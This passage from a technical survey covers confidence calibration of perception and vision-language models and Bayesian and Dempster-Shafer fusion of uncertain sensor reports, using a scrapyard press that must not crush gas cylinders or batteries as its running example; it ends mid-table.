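All of these repairs also assume that the calibration images resemble the ones the system will process in use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this assumption on satellite-image models by adding cloud to the images. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the ECE under cloud essentially unchanged. For one model, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud.

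A temperature chosen on clean images can worsen calibration on degraded ones. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested a vision-language model on food photographs. On clean photographs, the model was right more often than its confidence implied, so the best temperature was 0.50, which raised its confidence. On very dark photographs, where the model was mostly wrong, the same temperature increased the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

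Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding a few images unrelated to the task, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration set is an easy precaution that helps single models but not ensembles. Otherwise the yard needs labelled examples from the new conditions or a check on the image itself. For places that may be very dark, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model.

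### Confidence in vision-language models and agents

Vision-language models offer two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its answer. Internal confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of the answer, and outside users often cannot see it.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of ten models. On MMMU-Pro, a test of image questions from many academic subjects, OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 73.7 percent and an ECE of 0.047. GPT-4.1 was not much less accurate, at 65.0 percent, but its ECE was 0.321. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B had an ECE of 0.496. The results also varied by task, and o3's ECE rose to 0.242 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with diagrams. Newer models have since replaced all three.

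The confidence numbers that models state tend to cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models text-only questions and found that each model's three most common numbers made up between 78 and 92 percent of its confidence reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68.4 percent of questions and was right on 79 percent of those. Because those answers all have the same stated confidence, no threshold on it can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

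Ferdous compared stated and internal confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, using 100 photographs in each of 19 conditions. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. He measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On clean photographs, both kinds of confidence looked well calibrated because the model was right 99 percent of the time, but stated confidence scored 0.49 and internal confidence 0.92. In severe darkness, accuracy fell to 22 percent and internal confidence scored 0.62, which is hard to tell from chance with so few photographs.

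A larger experiment shows the same failure in fog. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, with visibility from 250 metres down to about 2 metres, and asked five small models to name a marked object from four options. Two of the models were tested on only some of the photographs.

| Visibility | Qwen3-VL-2B accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence |
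|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 m | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1.95 m | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25, and the model reached 0.99 without fog. Three of the other models also kept an internal confidence of 0.68 or more when their accuracy was no better than guessing. The fifth model's confidence was low everywhere and fell along with its accuracy. A common benchmark would have missed the failure because its five fog levels correspond to visibilities of roughly 55 to 110 metres, at which all five models still did nearly as well as on clear images. These distances are approximate because they depend on an estimated depth for each photograph.

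Fauzan and Surya then added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At 7.8 metres, the four confident models chose it on 85 to 97 percent of questions. When the option was worded "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B chose it on 53 percent of questions, down from 85 percent. The remaining model chose the longer version on 96 percent of clear images, so the option is useless for that model.

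Results were worse on the yes-or-no version of the task, which is closer to what a symbolic rule needs as input. When asked whether the marked object belonged to a named category, the confident models hardly used the extra option. In the thickest fog they answered "No" almost every time, with an internal confidence above 0.9. If the press queried such a model about whether a fogged image showed a gas cylinder, it would probably receive a confident "No", and the rule would treat the container as safe.

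Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains models to give one confidence for what they see and another for their reasoning. The visual descriptions had no correctness labels, so the method masks most of the image and measures how much the model's output changes. If the output barely changes, the description probably depends little on the image. Across 13 benchmarks, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.421 to 0.098.

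That figure concerns final answers. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether the trained models' confidence tracked the quality of their visual and reasoning steps, and found no improvement to match the lower ECE. Confidence tracked quality least well for the visual steps. A designer should therefore test the visual confidence against labelled facts before using it as the probability of a perceived fact.

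Agents that operate a computer through its screen show a related weakness in their actions. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) tested such agents on 1,800 feasible instructions, 822 that contradicted themselves and 874 that conflicted with what was on the screen. One agent, AgentCPM-GUI, succeeded on 84 percent of the feasible instructions but handled only about two instructions correctly in each of the other groups. The test did not measure confidence, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) did so for coding agents, which work on text. After 100 programming tasks, estimates of success averaged 61 to 77 percent, while actual success rates were 22 to 35 percent. Lin and colleagues add that averaging over whole runs can hide overconfidence in the later steps.

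### What the perception model should hand over

Each output should contain more than a label and a number. For the doubtful drum, a usable record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Calibrated distribution | Empty drum 0.42, gas cylinder 0.27, fire extinguisher 0.21, none of these 0.10 |
| Training base rate | Empty drum 0.70, gas cylinder 0.10, fire extinguisher 0.10, none of these 0.10 |
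| Observation | Scanner 2, image 48213 |
| Time of observation | 5 December, 14:03:27 |

Engineers who add a "none of these" label have to train and calibrate it on objects from outside the list, and its probability remains doubtful for objects unlike those. The label is right for a hydrogen tank in a sharp image but wrong for a drum behind a dirty scanner window, which is on the list but cannot be identified from the image. The fog experiment suggests offering "cannot tell" as a separate answer for such cases and stating the reason.

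The training base rate is the share of each label in the training images. A later component needs it to correct for a yard where cylinders are rarer or more common than in those images. If the calibration images had a different mix of labels, the record should include that mix too.

The identifier shows which observation an output is based on. If two programs both report "empty drum" from image 48213, a later component can count them as one piece of evidence. The record also names the scanner, because reports from different images may not be independent if the same dirty window spoiled both images.

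The record should include the time the scanner took the image, because the container's contents can change afterwards. A scan from 14:03 does not show a gas bottle that someone throws in at 14:10. Without the capture time, a scan that waited ten minutes in a queue would look new.

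## Combining reports with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine reports from perception models. It updates a prior, the probability of a statement before a report arrives, to a posterior, the probability of the statement given the report.

### The odds form

Let $B$ be the statement "this container holds a battery" and $r$ a report about it. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(B \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(r)}.$$

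The same rule holds for $\neg B$, "this container holds no battery", with the same denominator. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

$$\frac{P(B \mid r)}{P(\neg B \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid B)}{P(r \mid \neg B)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(\neg B)}.$$

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.95 means odds of 19. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the statement is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

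With several reports, the ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

$$\log O(B \mid r_1, \dots, r_n) = \log O(B) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(r_i \mid B)}{P(r_i \mid \neg B)},$$

where $O$ stands for odds. This holds only if the reports are conditionally independent. For someone who already knew whether the container held a battery, one report would then carry no information about the others. Durrant-Whyte (2001), in *Multi Sensor Data Fusion*, considers this usually reasonable, because the true state is often the only thing that the sources have in common. It also saves a lot of work. For ten sensors with three possible outputs each, a full table needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 probabilities for each state of the world, while conditional independence reduces that to 30.

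When there are more than two labels, a component combining reports multiplies the likelihoods for each label and rescales the products to sum to one. In an example from Durrant-Whyte, one sensor detects targets well but cannot distinguish type 1 from type 2. Its reading has probability 0.45 for a target of either type and 0.10 if there is no target. Another sensor distinguishes the types but often misses targets. Its reading has probability 0.45 for type 1, 0.10 for type 2 and 0.45 if there is no target. With equal priors, combining the readings gives type 1 a probability of 0.69 and the other two possibilities 0.15 each. Averaging the two sensors' outputs would have left type 1 at 0.45.

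### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose developers train and calibrate a battery detector on images of which half show batteries, and it gives a container a score of 0.95. The prior odds in those images are 1, so the odds of 19 come entirely from the image, and the likelihood ratio is 19. In general, if $s$ is the score and $b$ the share of positives in the calibration images,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{s}{1-s} \div \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

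In a yard where 1 percent of containers hold batteries, the prior odds are 1/99. The posterior odds are 19/99, so the probability of a battery is 19/118, or about 0.16.

Counting containers gives the same answer. Of 10,000 containers, 100 hold batteries. Suppose the detector gives this score to 38 percent of the containers with batteries and 2 percent of the others, a ratio of 19. Then 38 containers with batteries and 198 without get the score, so 16 percent of the 236 containers with this score hold batteries.

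For the press, the correction matters most when batteries are more common in the yard than in the calibration images. Suppose 1 percent of those images showed batteries and the detector gives a container a score of 0.005. The likelihood ratio is then about one half, so in a yard where 30 percent of containers hold batteries, the posterior is 0.18. This is above the acceptable risk for the press, 0.02, even though the raw score is well below it.

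The correction assumes that only the share of batteries has changed. If the yard's batteries are mostly small cylindrical cells, a ratio measured on larger batteries no longer applies. The yard then has to measure the ratio again on its own containers.

### Counting one image twice

Suppose two programs analyse image 48213 and both report 0.95 to a component that treats them as independent. The component multiplies the prior odds of 1/99 by 19 twice, which gives posterior odds of 361/99 and raises the probability of a battery from 0.16 with one report to 0.78 with two. This is double counting, because both reports come from the same image.

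Here the mistake only causes an unnecessary inspection, but when reports lower the probability of a battery, it can close the press. In the yard where 30 percent of containers have batteries, a score of 0.05 from the detector calibrated on a half-positive set of images has a likelihood ratio of 1/19. Counting the score once leaves a 0.022 probability of a battery, so the yard holds the container. Counting it twice leaves 0.001, so the press crushes the container if the other two conditions are certain.

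A component can also count the prior twice. If two detectors examine different images and each has already applied the 1 percent base rate, each reports a probability of 0.16. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.036, lower than either report, because the rarity of batteries has been counted twice. Durrant-Whyte describes a fusion centre that divides each incoming posterior by the shared prior before multiplying. In the yard, this recovers the two likelihood ratios of 19. Combining them with the base rate once gives 0.78, which is correct if the images are independent evidence.

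Sending likelihoods instead of posteriors avoids the problem. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes a military standard in which each node sends the probability of its sensor's output under each type of object. The fusion step then applies the prior, which is the expected mix of forces in the area. Existing military data links exchange final identifications instead, so the receiving node cannot assess the evidence behind them.

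### Modelling a shared cause of error

Different images can still share an error, for example if a scanner takes them through the same dirty window. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each node has a table of probabilities given its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead to it. The joint probability is the product

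$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)).$$

Suppose the window is dirty with probability 0.10. Through a clean window, the detector reports "no battery" for 5 percent of containers with batteries and 95 percent of those without. Through a dirty window, it always reports "no battery". For two such reports, the network adds up the clean and dirty cases:

$$P(\text{both} \mid B) = 0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \approx 0.102,$$

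$$P(\text{both} \mid \neg B) = 0.9 \times 0.95^2 + 0.1 \approx 0.912.$$

Together the two reports favour "no battery" by a factor of 8.9, compared with 6.6 for one report alone. Treating them as independent would give 43. In the yard where 30 percent of containers hold batteries, the probability of no battery is then:

| "No battery" reports | Treated as independent | With a node for the window |
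|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.953 |

The press requires a probability of at least 0.98, so a component that doesn't account for the window would trigger it after two reports. In the network, the probability stays below 0.98 however many times the same scanner reports "no battery". The third report even lowers it slightly, because repeated "no battery" reports are also evidence of a dirty window. Reports from two scanners whose windows get dirty independently would justify the 0.990.

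Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues (2006), in *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense*, tested a network of this kind on simulated radar data. The task was to tell a cone, roughly the shape of a warhead's re-entry vehicle, from a cylinder, roughly the shape of another part of the missile. Radar measurements such as apparent length depend on the viewing angle as well as on the shape. A naive Bayes classifier treats the measurements as independent given the shape, although one unusual angle can distort several of them together. The alternative network added a node for the angle. Its radar did not observe the angle, so the network summed over the possibilities:

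$$P(a \mid c, d) \propto P(a) \sum_b P(c \mid a, b)\,P(d \mid a, b)\,P(b),$$

where $a$ is the shape, $b$ the angle, and $c$ and $d$ are measurements.

Both classifiers separated the shapes well, but the one with the angle node did better, even with fewer measurements. The strongest version used four measurements and picked the cone out of a pair 99.9 percent of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because the data contained no noise and Maurer and colleagues built and tested the networks on the same data, a weakness they acknowledge.

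They also note that naive networks often perform nearly as well as ones that model dependence carefully. This is a fair argument for the simpler network when the task is to choose the more likely label, but a much weaker one when an irreversible action depends on the probability itself. In the window example, both methods make "no battery" the more likely label after two reports, but only the one that ignores the window gives it a probability above 0.98.

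The shared cause can also be in the model instead of the sensor. Maskell (2008), in *A Bayesian approach to fusing uncertain, imprecise and conflicting information*, gave a classifier ten identical images of a cone seen almost end-on, so that it looked much like a sphere. The classifier compared each image with stored outlines from nine viewing directions and treated any mismatch as fresh random noise. In one of nine runs its confidence rose steadily, although the last nine images added very little information. The mismatch came from gaps between the stored directions, so it was the same every time. When Maskell modelled those gaps explicitly, the repeated images changed the probabilities far less.

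### Virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule

There are two established ways to enter an uncertain report into a network. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares them using a medical test. One percent of people have a disease, and the test is positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who do not. A positive result raises the probability of disease to about 15 percent. But suppose someone reads the result in the dark and is only 80 percent sure it is positive.

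Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence treats the 80 percent as the strength of the evidence. It adds a node for the reading, which is four times as likely if the result is positive as if it is negative. The probability of disease is then about 3 percent.

Richard Jeffrey's rule treats the 80 percent as the final probability that the result is positive. It then averages the answers for the two possible results:

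$$0.8 \times 0.154 + 0.2 \times 0.001 \approx 0.12.$$

Jeffrey's rule gives 12 percent and virtual evidence gives 3 percent because only Jeffrey's rule assumes that the reader's 80 percent already accounts for the rarity of positive results. Because the disease is rare, the probability of a positive result is only about 6 percent before anyone reads it. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises that to 20 percent. Weighting Jeffrey's average by 0.20 and 0.80 instead of 0.80 and 0.20 then gives 3 percent, the same as virtual evidence. So the rules agree on what a given probability of a positive result implies about the disease.

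The same question determines how to enter a battery score of 0.95 when 1 percent of containers hold batteries. If half of the detector's calibration images showed batteries, the score should be entered as virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, which gives a battery probability of 0.16. If engineers calibrated the detector on the yard's own containers, 0.95 is already the posterior, and Jeffrey's rule keeps it unchanged. Using the ratio of 19 in this case would understate the probability of a battery about sixfold.

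The rules also differ when reports accumulate. Jacobs points out that the order of the reports affects the result under Jeffrey's rule but not under virtual evidence. Suppose two detectors, both calibrated on half-positive images, give the container 0.95 and 0.60. Virtual evidence multiplies their likelihood ratios, 19 and 1.5, and gives 0.22 in either order. Jeffrey's rule gives whichever number came last. Replacing the earlier number makes sense if the later one comes from a component that has already used it, but otherwise it discards evidence.

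No settled rule exists for choosing between Pearl's method and Jeffrey's. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) suggests that Pearl's method is suited to estimating the probability for one individual after a few tests, and Jeffrey's is suited to estimating the probability for a population after many. Each decision at the press concerns one container, so Pearl's method, virtual evidence, is usually the better choice if the hand-over record includes the base rate needed to compute the likelihood ratio.

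### Preventing double counting between components

Once components exchange conclusions as well as raw reports, shared evidence is harder to spot. Suppose program A combines image 48213 with a weight reading that has a likelihood ratio of 3, while program B combines the same image with a delivery note that has a ratio of 2. With the 1 percent prior, A's odds of a battery are 57/99 and B's are 38/99. Durrant-Whyte derives the correct combination from Bayes' rule:

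$$P(x \mid Z_A \cup Z_B) \propto \frac{P(x \mid Z_A)\,P(x \mid Z_B)}{P(x \mid Z_A \cap Z_B)},$$

where $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the two programs' sets of evidence, and the denominator covers what they share. Here they share the prior and the image, with odds of 19/99. Dividing by those gives odds of 114/99 and a probability of 0.54. A component that removed the duplicate prior but not the duplicate image would arrive at 0.96.

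To do this division, the component has to identify what the programs share. The direct solution is to tag every observation and pass the tags along with each conclusion, as the identifier in the hand-over record does. Durrant-Whyte warns that tagging scales poorly to large data sets and networks. A less demanding solution is a channel filter, which keeps a running total of what has crossed each link and sends only what is new. It works if there is just one path between any two components. If there are loops, evidence can also arrive by a route the filter does not monitor. Designers can remove the loops by switching off links, but the system then has to reconfigure itself when a remaining link fails.

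Agents that exchange estimates in a loop can become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two agents that take turns sending each other their estimates and fuse them as if they were independent. Suppose two robots each measure a position independently with a variance (expected squared error) of 1, then exchange estimates this way. After five messages, the last robot to update would calculate a variance of 1/13, or about 0.08. The actual variance would be about 0.53, because the estimate would still be based on only two measurements.

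When nobody can establish what two estimates share, a component can use a rule that is safe under any dependence. The best known is covariance intersection. For single numbers with variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, it computes

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{\omega}{v_A} + \frac{1-\omega}{v_B},$$

with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make $v$ small. The combined estimate weights the two inputs in the same proportions. As Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024), in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation*, explain, a conservative method of this kind guarantees that the stated error is not too small. That guarantee requires the input variances to be honest.

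Covariance intersection gives a less precise estimate than fusion that assumes independence. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. If they are independent, fusing them gives a variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection gives 1, the same as either estimate alone. With ten such estimates, the variance would still be 1 instead of 0.1. Durrant-Whyte calls the results often too conservative and far from optimal. Cros and colleagues reduce the loss of precision by using what designers know about the dependence between estimates, such as noise that affects all the agents.

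Covariance intersection applies to numerical estimates. The closest equivalent for a yes-or-no statement is a weighted average of the log odds, which counts the shared evidence once and discounts the rest. For programs A and B, equal weights give a probability of 0.32, while the correct probability is 0.54.

Discounting evidence is not always cautious. Here the evidence points to danger, so discounting it makes the container look safer than it is. A yard that cannot tell whether two reports overlap should calculate the probability with and without overlap, and hold the container if either result is above the acceptable risk.

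### Objections to priors and single numbers

Critics of Bayesian methods object that priors are arbitrary. A yard can estimate its base rate by opening containers, but a new yard has no records. If it assigns equal probabilities instead, the prior depends on how it lists the options. A battery is 50 percent likely if the options are "battery" and "no battery", but 75 percent likely if they are "lithium battery", "lead battery", "nickel battery" and "no battery". Maskell, who defends the Bayesian approach, concedes that nobody can be ignorant about every way of describing a quantity at once.

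The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which varies the prior and checks whether the decision changes. If the detector calibrated on half-positive images gives a score of 0.05 and the other two conditions are certain, the risk of a battery stays below 0.02 as long as fewer than about 28 percent of the yard's containers carry batteries. With a score of 0.95, the yard should hold the container unless fewer than about one in 930 carry them. People who disagree about the exact base rate can often agree on whether it is above or below these limits. If they cannot, the yard needs to measure the base rate.

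Another objection is that a single probability doesn't show how little someone knows. Bayesians reply by using a distribution over the probability. Suppose one yard has opened 100 containers and found one battery, while another has opened 10,000 and found 100. With a flat starting distribution over base rates, the 95 percent range is 0.2 to 5.4 percent in the first yard and 0.8 to 1.2 percent in the second. After a score of 0.95, the probability of a battery is then between 0.04 and 0.52 in the first yard and between 0.13 and 0.19 in the second.

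For a single container, the best action still depends only on the average over that distribution. The spread shows how much the answer could change after further inspections. It also matters for the yard as a whole, because an error in the base rate affects every container at once.

The same method can give less weight to a poorly trained model. Maskell considers two classifiers that disagree, one giving class A a probability of 0.95 and the other giving class B 0.95. Simple fusion gives each class 0.5. But the first classifier's parameters are very uncertain, perhaps because it had less training data. Averaging over its possible parameters reduces its likelihood ratio from about 20 to 1.6, and the fused probability of class B rises to about 0.92.

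Maskell also models the reliability of sources by adding the hypothesis that a source has made an error, so its report carries no information. In Zadeh's example of two experts who contradict each other, he finds that the most probable explanation is usually that one of them is wrong. Simple fusion gives a different conclusion, which is the most probable only if fewer than about 3 in 10,000 experts make such errors.

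Someone has to choose that error rate too, so the reply does not remove judgement, but it turns a hidden assumption of perfect reliability into a number that engineers can vary or measure. Suppose a working battery detector is wrong once in 1,000 scans, so that a report of "no battery" has a likelihood ratio of 999 in its favour. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the detector is stuck on one answer, with either answer equally likely, the ratio falls to about 90. Further scans with the same detector can never raise it above 99, so stronger evidence has to come from a source that fails independently.

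## Combining reports with Dempster-Shafer theory

Bayes' rule needs a prior probability that a container holds a battery, even if nobody has ever opened a container in that yard. Dempster-Shafer theory lets a component leave some or all of its weight uncommitted. Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Engineers use it for tasks such as identifying ships and aircraft from several sensors.

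### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts with a set of possibilities, $\Theta$, exactly one of which is true. A mass function $m$ assigns weights to subsets of $\Theta$, not only to single possibilities:

$$m(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad \sum_{A \subseteq \Theta} m(A) = 1.$$

Mass on a set supports the set as a whole without favouring any of its members. Suppose a scanner can distinguish drums from pressurised objects but not gas cylinders from fire extinguishers. It might assign a mass of 0.5 to "drum", 0.3 to the pair "cylinder or extinguisher", and 0.2 to the set of all three.

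Belief in a statement is the total mass that implies it, and plausibility is the total mass that does not contradict it:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B).$$

For "the object is pressurised", belief is 0.3 and plausibility is 0.5, because the 0.2 mass on the whole set is compatible with a pressurised object but doesn't imply one. For "cylinder" alone, belief is 0 and plausibility is still 0.5.

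The gap between belief and plausibility separates ignorance from a known 50-50 chance:

| What the yard has done | Mass on "battery" | Mass on "no battery" | Mass on either | Belief in "battery" | Plausibility of "battery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened 10,000 containers, half with batteries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opened none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A single probability of 0.5 would describe both yards. Bayesians can also express the difference between the yards, but they need a distribution over the base rate.

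In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer's main model for assigning masses is a witness who may or may not be reliable. In his example, his friend Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. Her statement is true if she is reliable, and may still be true by luck if she isn't. Her report therefore puts a mass of 0.9 on "a limb fell" and 0.1 on "fell or did not fall". It puts no mass on "did not fall" alone, because an unreliable witness gives no evidence for the opposite of what she says.

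### Dempster's rule

Suppose an X-ray scanner and a gas sensor give conflicting reports on whether a container is safe to crush. The scanner assigns a mass of 0.9 to "safe" and 0.1 to "either". The gas sensor assigns 0.8 to "unsafe" and 0.2 to "either".

Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other, and gives each product to the intersection of the two sets:

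$$(m_1 \oplus m_2)(A) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad \kappa = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the conflict, the combined weight on incompatible sets.

| | Gas sensor: unsafe (0.8) | Gas sensor: either (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scanner: safe (0.9)** | Conflict, 0.72 | Safe, 0.18 |
| **Scanner: either (0.1)** | Unsafe, 0.08 | Either, 0.02 |

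The rule discards the conflict of 0.72 and divides the rest by 0.28. That leaves 0.64 on "safe", 0.29 on "unsafe" and 0.07 on "either". Belief in "safe" is 0.64 and its plausibility is 0.71. Even the plausibility is far below the 0.98 required to use the press, so the yard holds the container.

Shafer's witness example explains why the rule divides by 0.28. The scanner and the gas sensor contradict each other, so they cannot both be reliable, which rules out a case that had probability 0.72. Of the remaining 0.28, the scanner alone is reliable in 0.18, the gas sensor alone in 0.08, and neither in 0.02. The belief of 0.64 is therefore the ordinary conditional probability that the scanner is reliable, given that at least one of the two is not. The example also shows that the rule assumes each source's reliability is independent of the other's. If a component enters the scanner's report twice,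 belief in "safe" rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Bayes' rule has the same double-counting problem.

The rule is most useful when sensors differ in which targets they can tell apart. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015), an Australian defence report, gives an example with three possible targets, one friendly, one hostile and one neutral. One sensor assigns them masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Another can recognise the hostile type but cannot separate the other two, so it assigns 0.4 to hostile and 0.6 to "friendly or neutral", without having to split the 0.6 between them. The conflict is 0.44, and the combined masses are 0.75 for friendly, 0.14 for hostile and 0.11 for neutral.

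High conflict is a reason to suspect that a source has failed, but it can also occur when sources agree. For example, two detectors that each spread their mass evenly over ten labels agree completely, yet their conflict is 0.9.

### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to the rule in 1979. Two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a tumour. The other assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. (Zadeh used 0.99 and 0.01.) The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, and its product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The remaining 0.99 is conflict, which the rule removes by dividing 0.01 by 0.01. The result is full belief in a tumour, which both doctors considered unlikely.

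Dezert and Smarandache show in *DSmT* that Dempster's rule would return certainty for the tumour whether the doctors gave it a mass of one in a million or one half.

The same arithmetic could lead the scrapyard press to crush a gas cylinder. Suppose a scanner assigns 0.9 to "empty drum" and 0.1 to "car part", while a camera assigns 0.9 to "gas cylinder" and 0.1 to "car part". Dempster's rule then assigns 1 to "car part", so the object is treated as certainly harmless.

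Defenders of the rule reply that Bayes' rule gives the same result. With equal priors and the doctors' numbers as likelihoods, it multiplies 0.9 by 0 for meningitis, 0 by 0.9 for concussion and 0.1 by 0.1 for a tumour, so the tumour gets probability 1. Blasch, Dezert and Pannetier state in *Overview of Dempster-Shafer and Belief Function Tracking Methods* (2013) that when all the mass is on single possibilities, Dempster's rule agrees with Bayesian reasoning only if the prior is uniform. With any other prior, multiplying two posteriors counts the prior twice. *Is Shafer General Bayes?* (2013) adds that the numbers also agree when one source puts all its mass on a single set, because Dempster's rule then amounts to ordinary conditioning.

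If both rules give the absurd answer, the inputs are more likely to be at fault. Each doctor gave one diagnosis a zero, so no evidence could make it possible. The result is very sensitive to those zeros. If each doctor moves 0.001 from the favoured diagnosis to the excluded one, the mass on a tumour falls from 1 to 0.85. If each moves 0.01, it falls to 0.36. Allowing for a 1 percent chance that each doctor's whole report is worthless has a similar effect, lowering the mass to 0.40. Maskell's Bayesian treatment also located the problem in the inputs, by adding the hypothesis that an expert has made an error.

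According to R Project's *Zadeh Example*, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the modelling was at fault, not Dempster's rule. The page reworks Zadeh's numbers, assuming that the doctors were considering different lists of diseases and that the patient has whatever one doctor or the other found. This assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and almost nothing to a tumour.

### The critics' answer

Florea, Dezert and colleagues, in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, object that this defence changes Zadeh's problem instead of solving it. Allowing for unreliable sources requires knowing how unreliable they are, and nobody can measure that for an expert facing a problem that has never occurred before. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* similarly objects to the advice to check the conflict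 before trusting the result, because there is no theoretical way to decide beforehand how much conflict is too much, and someone may have to make the decision anyway.

*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Tchamova and Dezert, 2012) gives the critics another example, in which the amount of conflict does not affect the result. In a version set in the yard, the scanner puts 0.6 on "drum" and 0.4 on "drum or car part". The camera puts 0.8 on "gas cylinder", 0.1 on "drum or car part" and 0.1 on the whole set. The conflict is 0.8, and the combined masses are 0.6 on "drum" and 0.4 on "drum or car part", exactly what the scanner reported. The camera's report has no influence, and the result would be the same if the camera had put only 0.1 on "gas cylinder" and divided the rest between the other two sets.

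Tchamova and Dezert reject the obvious defence, that the scanner has ruled out a cylinder and the camera provides no other information. They object that it treats one source's partial information as absolute truth and adjusts the other source to fit, although both are supposed to be equally reliable.

They are right that this behaviour is dangerous, but a zero is again the cause. Suppose the scanner leaves 0.05 on the whole set and scales its other masses down to match. The plausibility of a cylinder then rises from 0 to 0.19, and the yard holds the object. A source that feeds an irreversible action should therefore never give a hazard zero plausibility. Software can easily break this rule by accident. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but a component that passes on only the top two labels sets the rest to zero.

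Zadeh drew a narrower conclusion, that some evidence should not be combined at all. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) treats a mass function as a summary of a database table. Two mass functions can then be combined only if some pair of tables they could summarize would merge without contradiction. This excludes combination whenever one source puts mass on a set that overlaps none of the other's, such as "meningitis" in the doctors' example. It also excludes combining the scanner with the gas sensor, although both assigned some mass to "either". The scanner's masses require a probability of at least 0.9 that the container is safe, while the gas sensor's allow at most 0.2, so no single table could fit both. Yen (2013) replies in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the restriction disappears if each mass function is conditional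 on its own evidence. Only total conflict then prevents combination, and Dempster's rule is already undefined in that case. Yen's argument shows that the rule can be applied to the doctors' example, but it doesn't show that the result is a good one.

### Other ways to handle conflict

The main alternatives differ in where they send the conflicting mass, and each choice reflects a different explanation of why the sources disagree.

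Before the reports are combined, discounting multiplies a source's masses by the probability that the source is working and moves the remainder to the whole set. This is the natural choice if engineers have measured how often each source fails.

Yager's rule assigns all the conflicting mass to the whole set, which treats disagreement as ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule assumes that when two sources conflict, at least one of them is right. If one supports "drum" and the other "cylinder", the rule assigns the product of their masses to "drum or cylinder". Florea and colleagues' adaptive rule shifts gradually from intersections to unions as the conflict grows.

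Smets's model leaves the conflict on the empty set. This open-world approach allows for an incomplete list of possibilities, so mass on the empty set may mean that the truth is something not on the list, such as a hydrogen tank. The Australian report warns that, in a military setting, treating an incomplete list as complete could make a friendly target look hostile.

Proportional redistribution returns each conflicting product to the two sets that caused it, in proportion to their masses. For the scanner and the gas sensor, it splits 0.72 in the ratio 0.9 to 0.8, so "safe" gets back 0.38 and "unsafe" 0.34. Applied to that case, the rules give:

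| Rule | Safe | Unsafe | Either | Empty set | Plausibility of "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
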